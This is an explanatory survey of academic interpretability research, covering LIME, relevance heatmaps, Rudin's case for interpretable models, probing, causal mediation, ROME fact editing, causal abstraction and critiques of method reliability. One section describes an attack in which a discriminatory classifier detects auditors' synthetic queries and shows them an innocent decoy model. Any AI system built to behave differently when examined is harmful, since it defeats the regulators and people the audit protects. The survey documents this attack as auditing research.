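# University Interpretability Research Groups and the People Who Lead Them

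## Explaining single predictions, and the case against it, 2015 to 2022

Interpretability is research into how a trained AI system produces its outputs, in terms that people can check. Both AI companies and universities do it. Some of the best-known university groups are led by David Bau at Northeastern University, Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Haifa, Jacob Andreas at MIT, Ellie Pavlick at Brown, and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, all of whom study language models. Before that work became common, and for a while alongside it, other groups tried to explain one prediction at a time, mostly from classifiers, models that sort pictures, texts or people into classes.

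The head of a university group is usually a professor, who raises grant money, chooses problems, and recruits and supervises the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who write most of the code and run most of the experiments. In computer science papers, the students' names tend to come first and the professor's last.

These groups mostly study neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. During training, a program runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the errors. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations, which are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, change.

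"Black box", the usual name for such a system, is slightly odd, because anyone who has the network's files can read all of these numbers. But there are millions or billions of them, and hardly any has a meaning that a person could state. One response is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. Another is to build an inherently interpretable model, simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. A third, mechanistic interpretability, takes the complicated network as it is and tries to identify the internal computations that cause its behaviour.

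A model that scores well on test data can still be dangerous to use, which is one reason to explain its predictions. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) retells a well-known case. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that a hospital could send the low-risk ones home. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the data, because doctors had treated asthmatics more aggressively, but it would have been dangerous to use in deciding whom to treat. Caruana's model was simple enough that the team could find the asthma term and remove it, whereas the same pattern would have been harder to detect in a black box.

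### Explaining from outside and from inside

The most influential post-hoc method came from the University of Washington. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs no access to the weights. It only needs to send inputs to the model and read the outputs. To explain one prediction, LIME goes through these steps:

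1. It rewrites the input as a row of on/off switches. For a text, each switch is a word that is present or absent. For a picture, each switch is a patch of similar pixels, visible or greyed out.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by turning off random sets of switches.
3. It runs every copy through the black box and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
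5. It fits a small linear model to the weighted copies, using at most a fixed number of switches (ten in many of the tests). The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of an input $x$ is the simple model $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g)$$

$f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate from the family $G$ of simple models, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a list of on/off switches. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, so errors near the original count most. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The method assumes that a function can be very complicated overall and still be close to linear near a single point.

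LIME helped reveal a flaw in a classifier trained on old newsgroup posts to separate those about Christianity from those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right 57.3% of the time. A version trained on cleaned-up posts was right 69.0% of the time, despite scoring lower on the original test.

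In a well-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two predictions were wrong, with a husky in snow labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled a husky. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

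That is a large effect, but the test was easy because the flaw was crude and planted, and nearly half the students had already guessed it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The result supports the claim that LIME can confirm a suspicion, but it is much weaker evidence that LIME would reveal a subtle fault nobody suspects.

A LIME explanation also doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive", and a reader may wrongly expect it to do the same in other sentences. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the linear model with an if-then rule. In this example, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the prediction is "positive", which holds for at least 95% of the altered sentences that contain both words. The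 algorithm looks for the most widely applicable rule that meets this threshold. When an input doesn't meet the rule's conditions, the user knows that the explanation doesn't cover it. In a user study, people with anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations.

In Berlin, the groups of Wojciech Samek at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Klaus-Robert Müller at the Technische Universität worked from inside the model instead. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that starts from the network's output score and hands it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

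$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the connecting weight. In the basic form of the rule, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original output. Plotting these scores over the image produces a heatmap.

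The heatmaps soon turned up something embarrassing in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 labelled photographs. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works from statistics of small image patches. On horses the two were nearly level, with average precision of 81.60% and 80.45%. But the deep network's heatmap lit up on the horse, and the Fisher vector classifier's lit up in the bottom left corner, on a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. When they pasted one onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was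 in fact watching its trainer's reactions.)

Like the older classifier, the deep network sometimes cheated. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps from the whole dataset by computer and found that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the picture's edge, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. People inspecting heatmaps by hand had missed this. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reported that the watermark on a horse picture was again highly relevant to another deep network, VGG16, trained on the same photographs.

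The copyright tag is probably the best evidence from this period that explaining single predictions is worth doing. The heatmap suggested a hypothesis, and cutting out the tag or pasting it in confirmed it. Most published heatmaps were never tested this way.

### What counts as an explanation

By 2017 Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications from the previous five years on interpretability in machine learning, but researchers did not agree on what the word meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), written at the University of California, San Diego, Lipton argued that people were using it for several different things. Lipton divided transparency into three separable properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency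 concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it arrives at a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation is separate from transparency and may tell the user something useful without showing how the model works.

Lipton used these distinctions to question the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and even a small one can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. They give reasons after the fact, and those reasons can be misleading. Lipton's example is admissions decisions that people justify by "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis is race or gender. An explanation method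 tuned to satisfy its users could also learn to produce misleading reasons.

If there are several meanings, there should be several tests, and here the most useful proposal came from Finale Doshi-Velez, who leads a group at Harvard, and Been Kim of Google. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, started from the question of when anyone needs an explanation at all. A system that sorts letters by postal code does not need one. The need arises when the statement of the problem is incomplete, for instance because nobody can list every way a car might fail, or write down "fair" as a formula. They then set out three levels of evaluation:

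- Application-grounded: real experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation. This costs the most and is the most convincing.
- Human-grounded: lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation.
- Functionally-grounded: no people take part, and a formal stand-in such as the number of rules measures quality. This makes sense only if earlier human experiments have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

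By this scale, the evidence for LIME looks decent but incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it without people, finding that it recovered over 90% of the features that simple models used, and also tested it with crowd workers and students. They did not test it at the top level, with a doctor or a judge deciding real cases.

### A racist classifier with a clean explanation

All of these tests assumed that the model's builder was honest. Sameer Singh, one of LIME's three inventors, had moved to the University of California, Irvine, by 2019, and he worked with Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard to study what happens when the builder is dishonest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and must let a regulator query it. SHAP, a close relative of LIME, takes its weighting from game theory so that the features'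 contributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and an average one.

The attack uses a weakness in step 2 of LIME. Altered copies of a real case tend not to look like real cases. Random changes to a defendant's record produce combinations that no actual record contains, and a second classifier can learn to spot them. So the attacker builds a model with two faces:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

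The biased classifier $f$ decided purely by race or gender, while the innocent-looking $\psi$ used a decoy feature unrelated to either. The system used $f$ for real people and $\psi$ for most of the explanation method's artificial queries. Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest. They also used data on crime in 1,994 communities and on 1,000 German loan applicants. The results below are for held-out cases, with a single decoy feature.

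| Dataset | Sole basis of the biased classifier | LIME: explanation shifted to the decoy | SHAP: explanation shifted off the sensitive feature | SHAP attack: decisions that still matched the biased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy's went from zero to 0.42. The classifier built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased classifier on every held-out case. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The attack on it sometimes changed the classifier's decisions, as the last column shows, and with two decoys it kept race from ranking first in only 67% of COMPAS cases. An attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP.

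This makes the standard forms of these methods nearly useless for auditing an unwilling company, and researchers were still looking for defences years later, as in *SHLIME* (2025). It does not show that LIME is wrong about models that were not built to deceive, but it does point to a problem with explaining them, since LIME still relies on their behaviour on inputs that would never occur. The experiment left open whether methods that work from gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in the input) have the same weakness. Heatmaps for images had a different problem. Also in 2019, a team that included Müller showed that a picture's heatmap could be altered almost at will by changes to the picture too small for people to see.

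### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, who leads a group at Duke University, thought that better explanations were the wrong goal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2019), she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use inherently interpretable models instead.

Rudin's first argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when. This holds for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. But an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be correct about one important thing, as with the copyright tag. Rudin more or less grants this in discussing a chest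 X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the images, a fault that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but get the reasons wrong. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that age and criminal record correlate with race in these data, so a model that imitates COMPAS can use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal record. Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same picture, one for the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. The heatmaps look essentially the same, and they show where in the image the evidence is but not what the network does with it.

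The argument also rests on how people use the scores. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves, and some may not know that the score leaves it out. The score also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

All this would matter less if black boxes were simply more accurate. Rudin's most contested premise is that, for data in tables with meaningful columns, they usually are not. In work on New York City's power grid, different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, and the real gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and fixing them. For new arrests, an algorithm called CORELS searched for the rule list that minimises

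$$\frac{1}{n}\,(\text{number of cases misclassified}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules})$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, it found the best possible list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Matching COMPAS alone would not prove much, because experts designed it by hand, but Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods did no better than interpretable ones on the same problem.

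Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect this elsewhere. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. When data is limited, many quite different models often fit it about equally well, so the set is large. A large and varied set probably contains a simple model, which is a good reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee finding it.

Rudin therefore proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version of this rule would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and several co-authors complained that review articles still failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

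### Does the argument reach large language models?

Rudin was writing before large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The premises about faithfulness apply well to these models, if anything more strongly, because a language model will give fluent reasons for its answer on request. Lipton had already described a system in which one model chose actions and another learned to produce the sort of explanation that human players had given, and warned that the explanations might be plausible without describing the decision. The same doubt applies to a language model's account of itself. LIME doesn't avoid the problem either, since a prompt with random words missing is also unlike anything a user would normally type.

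The premise about accuracy may not hold for language, and Rudin's evidence does not show that it does. Her evidence comes from tables whose columns each mean something on their own, like age or number of arrests, whereas a single word in a sentence means little without the others. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that almost no interpretable rule-based system suited text or images, because the number of possible features is so large. Nobody has since written a short rule list that can translate a novel or fix a program. The Rashomon argument does not support the premise here, because it depends on a wide variety of models performing about equally well, and only one family of very large neural networks performs well on open-ended language tasks.

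Rudin's answer for images, where the same difficulty arises, was a network with an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It identifies a sparrow, for example, because the bird's head looks like a sparrow's head in a training picture. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary one it came from. Similar designs are possible for text. Sankaran describes "concept bottleneck" models, which force every prediction to pass through a set of concepts that people can name and edit. But in the bird network, the layers that determine which parts look alike are still an ordinary deep network. A language model built this way would be somewhat easier to inspect, but far less transparent than three rules about age and prior arrests.

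Rudin's rule would forbid a court from using a language model to predict new arrests from a defendant's age and record, and the Florida results suggest that the court would lose nothing by using a simple model instead. For tasks that only a language model can do, there is no equally good simple model to switch to, so anyone who wants to know how the model reached its answer has to study the network itself.

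## From reading language models to changing them, 2016 to 2026

Much of the early work on how neural language models work internally came from computational linguists, who started with grammar because they already knew what a correct answer required. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that matches the verb to the last noun gets this sentence wrong. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor.

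Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a large test. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off just before a verb. They used a small part of these to train an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on 0.83% of the rest. Most of the sentences were easy, since even a version that saw only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. With four attractors before the verb, the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time and the noun-only version up to 84%.

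Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. One made errors on 6.78% of sentences overall, and a far larger one from Google made errors on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach this kind of grammar. But *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that by 2018 a team that included Linzen had found high accuracy in four languages from LSTMs trained only to predict the next word. Linzen now leads a group at New York University.

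Willem Zuidema's group at the University of Amsterdam studied what a network computes on the way to its answer, which agreement tests don't measure. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal How Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small networks on sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), given one symbol at a time. A network could solve this sum by finishing the inner bracket first, which gives −1 after the 3, or by keeping a running total, which at the same point is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The group trained a linear model to predict each of these numbers from the network's activations. On 5,000 longer sums, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at only 0.52 with the bracket results.

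The group called this linear model a diagnostic classifier. It is now usually called a probe, meaning a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations.

A year later the same group used probes to change a network. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, paused an LSTM just after the subject of a sentence and used a probe to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They then adjusted the activations to move the probe's prediction towards the correct answer, and let the network continue. This is called an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights to see how the output changes. The network then gave the correct verb form a higher probability in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%. This suggests that the network used the information the probe was reading, since changing a pattern it did not use would have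 had no effect. It does not mean that the network had become better at grammar, because the experimenters had supplied the answer.

### When the probe does the learning

Most researchers at the time used probes without intervening, and the probes became more ambitious. Linguists draw a sentence's structure as a tree of links between words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was". "Store" stands right beside "was" but is four links away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a network's activations encode the whole tree as distances:

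$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for word $i$, and the probe learns only the matrix $B$. Training picks the $B$ that brings these squared distances as close as possible to the number of links between the words in trees drawn by people. The matrix is necessary because the raw distances also reflect word meaning and everything else in the activations. To get the tree for a new sentence, the program links the words so that the total distance is as small as possible.

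The probe recovered 82.5% of the links on BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, but failed on word vectors that ignore context. John Hewitt, who now leads a group at Columbia, wrote in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe shows only whether that particular probe can extract a property from a model, not whether the model has learned it.

A probe's accuracy can overstate what a language model has learned, because a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label each word with its part of speech. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always get label 17. No network could have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy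 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the neural network's 97.3% is very weak evidence about ELMo. The control also changed how ELMo's layers compared. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second was more selective, so some of the first layer's lead may have come from words that were easier to recognise and memorise.

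Ivan Titov's group, at Edinburgh and Amsterdam, suggested measuring how hard the probe has to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Alice sends a small first block uncompressed. Both train the same probe on it, use the probe to compress the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. The length of the whole message is

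$$L = n_1\log_2 K \;+\; \sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of examples in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it sees the activations $x_j$. If the activations encode the labels plainly, the probe learns them from few examples and the message is short. On ELMo's first layer the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, although the accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was actually higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), and message length still put the two in the right order.

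Control tasks have critics too. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ranked worst on selectivity but best on the paper's other tests, and the paper then questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Researchers still use control tasks, with changes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations, copied from a model's written reasoning, would help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperformed this control.

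### Belinkov and the difference between encoding and use

Even a selective probe shows only that a network encodes a property, not that the network uses it. Yonatan Belinkov, who had been probing translation systems for grammatical features since 2017, helped to show this difference. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property such as verb tense made no difference to the right answer, and probes still found the property in the activations.

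Belinkov was also one of three joint lead authors of a method that measures use directly. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed it from statistics, where it separates a treatment's direct effect from the effect that passes through some intermediate step. Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a language model tends to give "she" a higher probability than "he". Let $y$ be the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises $y$, and the size of the rise is the total effect. To find out how much of it passes through one neuron $z$, the experimenter leaves "nurse" in the prompt and sets only that neuron to the value it had for "man":

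$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})}-1 \qquad\qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\; z \leftarrow z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})}-1$$

This method measures a change in what the model does. It doesn't require training a probe, which could memorise the answer. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect.

### ROME: moving the Space Needle

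As a doctoral student at MIT, David Bau found units in image-generating networks that corresponded to trees, and switching them off removed trees from the pictures. Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov (2022) combined this kind of editing with causal mediation in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and called their method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 48 layers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's activations separately. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". To find where this fact comes from, they did the following:

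1. They ran the prompt normally and saved all the activations.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" collapsed.
3. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations for one word at one layer, and recorded how far "Seattle" recovered.

Restoring the late layers at the last word of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. Restoring the middle layers at the end of the subject's name also helped, which was more interesting, and the feed-forward parts mattered most there.

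The edit relies on an idea from Mor Geva, who now leads a group at Tel Aviv University. Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that a feed-forward layer computes roughly $f(xK^{\top})V$. Each row of $K$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text. One key, for example, responded to passages about television shows. The matching row of $V$ is a value, and the layer adds more of it to its output the more strongly the key responds. In the upper layers, the values tend to favour words that plausibly come next.

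ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one such layer as a memory. Let $k_*$ be the key for "Space Needle", and let $v_*$ be a value, found by optimisation, that makes the model continue with "Paris". The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text and keeps the change to their values small.

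On a test set of false facts like this one, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one essentially every time, and for about 96% of reworded prompts. On similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before any editing. Ordinary retraining on the new fact lowered that figure to about 40%. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), changed thousands of facts at once.

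Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection between tracing and editing by editing facts at many layers and comparing the results with the tracing. Some layers were much better places to edit than others, but the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which. An edit could work well in a layer where tracing had found little, so a successful edit did not prove that tracing had found where the fact was stored.

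One likely reason is that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute, wherever the original fact was stored. Causal tracing still shows which activations are enough to restore an answer, but neither it nor a successful edit shows which weights store the fact.

### Testing for a whole algorithm

Finding where a model stores a fact also reveals little about how it combines several pieces of information. At Stanford, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts returned to the kind of question Zuidema's group had asked, but used interventions instead of probes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, 2021) gave a formal test of whether a simpler algorithm correctly describes a network's internal causes and effects.

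A network that adds three numbers might add the first two, store the result $s$ somewhere, and then add the third. To test this hypothesis, researchers can run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy the activations thought to hold $s$ from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run's output should change from 6 to 12, because $s$ is now 9 and 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

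To run this test, one has to know which activations to swap, and a network rarely gives a concept a neuron of its own. Many researchers assume that a concept is a direction instead, a particular pattern of change across many activations. Victor Veitch's group at the University of Chicago made this linear representation hypothesis precise. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from word pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". If $\gamma$ is the vector the model uses to score each possible next word, male-to-female is a direction $\bar\gamma$ when

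$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma, \quad \alpha > 0$$

and the same holds, with different values of $\alpha$, for "man" and "woman" and other such pairs. A language model's score for a word is the product of $\gamma$ and a vector $\lambda$ that represents the text so far, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \alpha\,\lambda^{\top}\bar\gamma$$

A linear probe can therefore read the concept from $\lambda$. Changing the concept requires a second direction, which can be added to $\lambda$ to make "queen" more likely than "king" without also, say, switching the text from English to French. Park and colleagues proved that the directions for reading and changing a concept match if one measures angles using the inner product $u^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v$, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They tested this on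 LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, all expressible as pairs of single words, unlike a concept such as "deception", which has no obvious pair.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models sometimes do a task without a tidy algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin, Anja Reusch, Aaron Mueller and Belinkov, appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. It examined how open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do short sums without writing out any steps. The team used interventions to find the parts of the model that mattered, then studied individual neurons in them.

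They found many neurons that each follow a crude rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond to pairs of numbers whose difference is between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the score of every answer in that range. Another might respond when the answer should end in 8. Neither can subtract, but both raise the score of 158, and with enough such rules the right answer usually gets the highest score. Real neurons are messier than these examples. One in layer 30 raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", but also of "948" and "891".

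The group tested this by switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a given sum, which hurt accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. So these models neither carry digits as a schoolchild does nor simply recall memorised sums. The result applies to answers given in a single step, and a model that writes out its working can use a proper method.

By then there were dozens of ways to find the important parts of a model, but papers rarely tested them on the same problems. A large team led by Mueller and including Geiger, Bau and Belinkov built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) to compare these methods. One half tests how well each method finds a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a task with the rest disabled. The other half tests how well it finds a variable in an algorithm, like $s$ above, using interchange interventions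 to score the result.

In the second half, the best method, from Geiger and Potts's line of work, learns which directions to swap. Sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons. These autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Many researchers had hoped that the features would be the natural units of a model. The 2026 entries in Bau Lab's *Publications* include work on protein-folding networks and on how language models track characters' beliefs.

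### Dead salmon

A benchmark can rank methods without showing that any of them is reliable. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from a group in Grenoble, collected similar cases in AI. Heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction had all produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

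The proposed remedy is to run the same method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how often they score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment in training, since the test used only 1,000 sentences and the gap was growing in the later layers. In a small language model called Pythia-160m, however, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places did clearly better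 on the final trained layers than on random ones.

Interventions have a different weakness, which a toy network can illustrate. The network copies its input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. It still works perfectly if either unit is disabled, so either one can look like the whole circuit. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Swapping activations does help, since setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the claim that only $B$ matters. But if the search for which activations to swap is flexible enough, even a random network can appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

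A later version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers several objections. One is that better methods will solve the problem. The paper responds that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines for probes, were statistical controls that researchers added one at a time. Someone who believes, in line with the theory of causal abstraction, that a network implements one particular algorithm can also accept the critique, but then needs evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. It is obvious which swaps to try in the toy network, but in a large language model, backup pathways may matter only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose them.

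## Shared computers, grants and company ties, 2022 to 2026

GPT-2 XL, the main model in the ROME experiments, has about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, learned in training) and runs on a single graphics processor. Some later models were several hundred times larger, and the companies that built the best ones mostly kept the parameters secret. Customers could send prompts to these secret models and read the replies, which is enough for LIME, but probes and interventions require access to the activations.

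Open-weight models give researchers access to activations, but someone still has to pay for the hardware to run them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, gave the example of a model with 530 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up about a terabyte of GPU memory. The server the team used for its speed tests had eight GPUs with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to hold the model.

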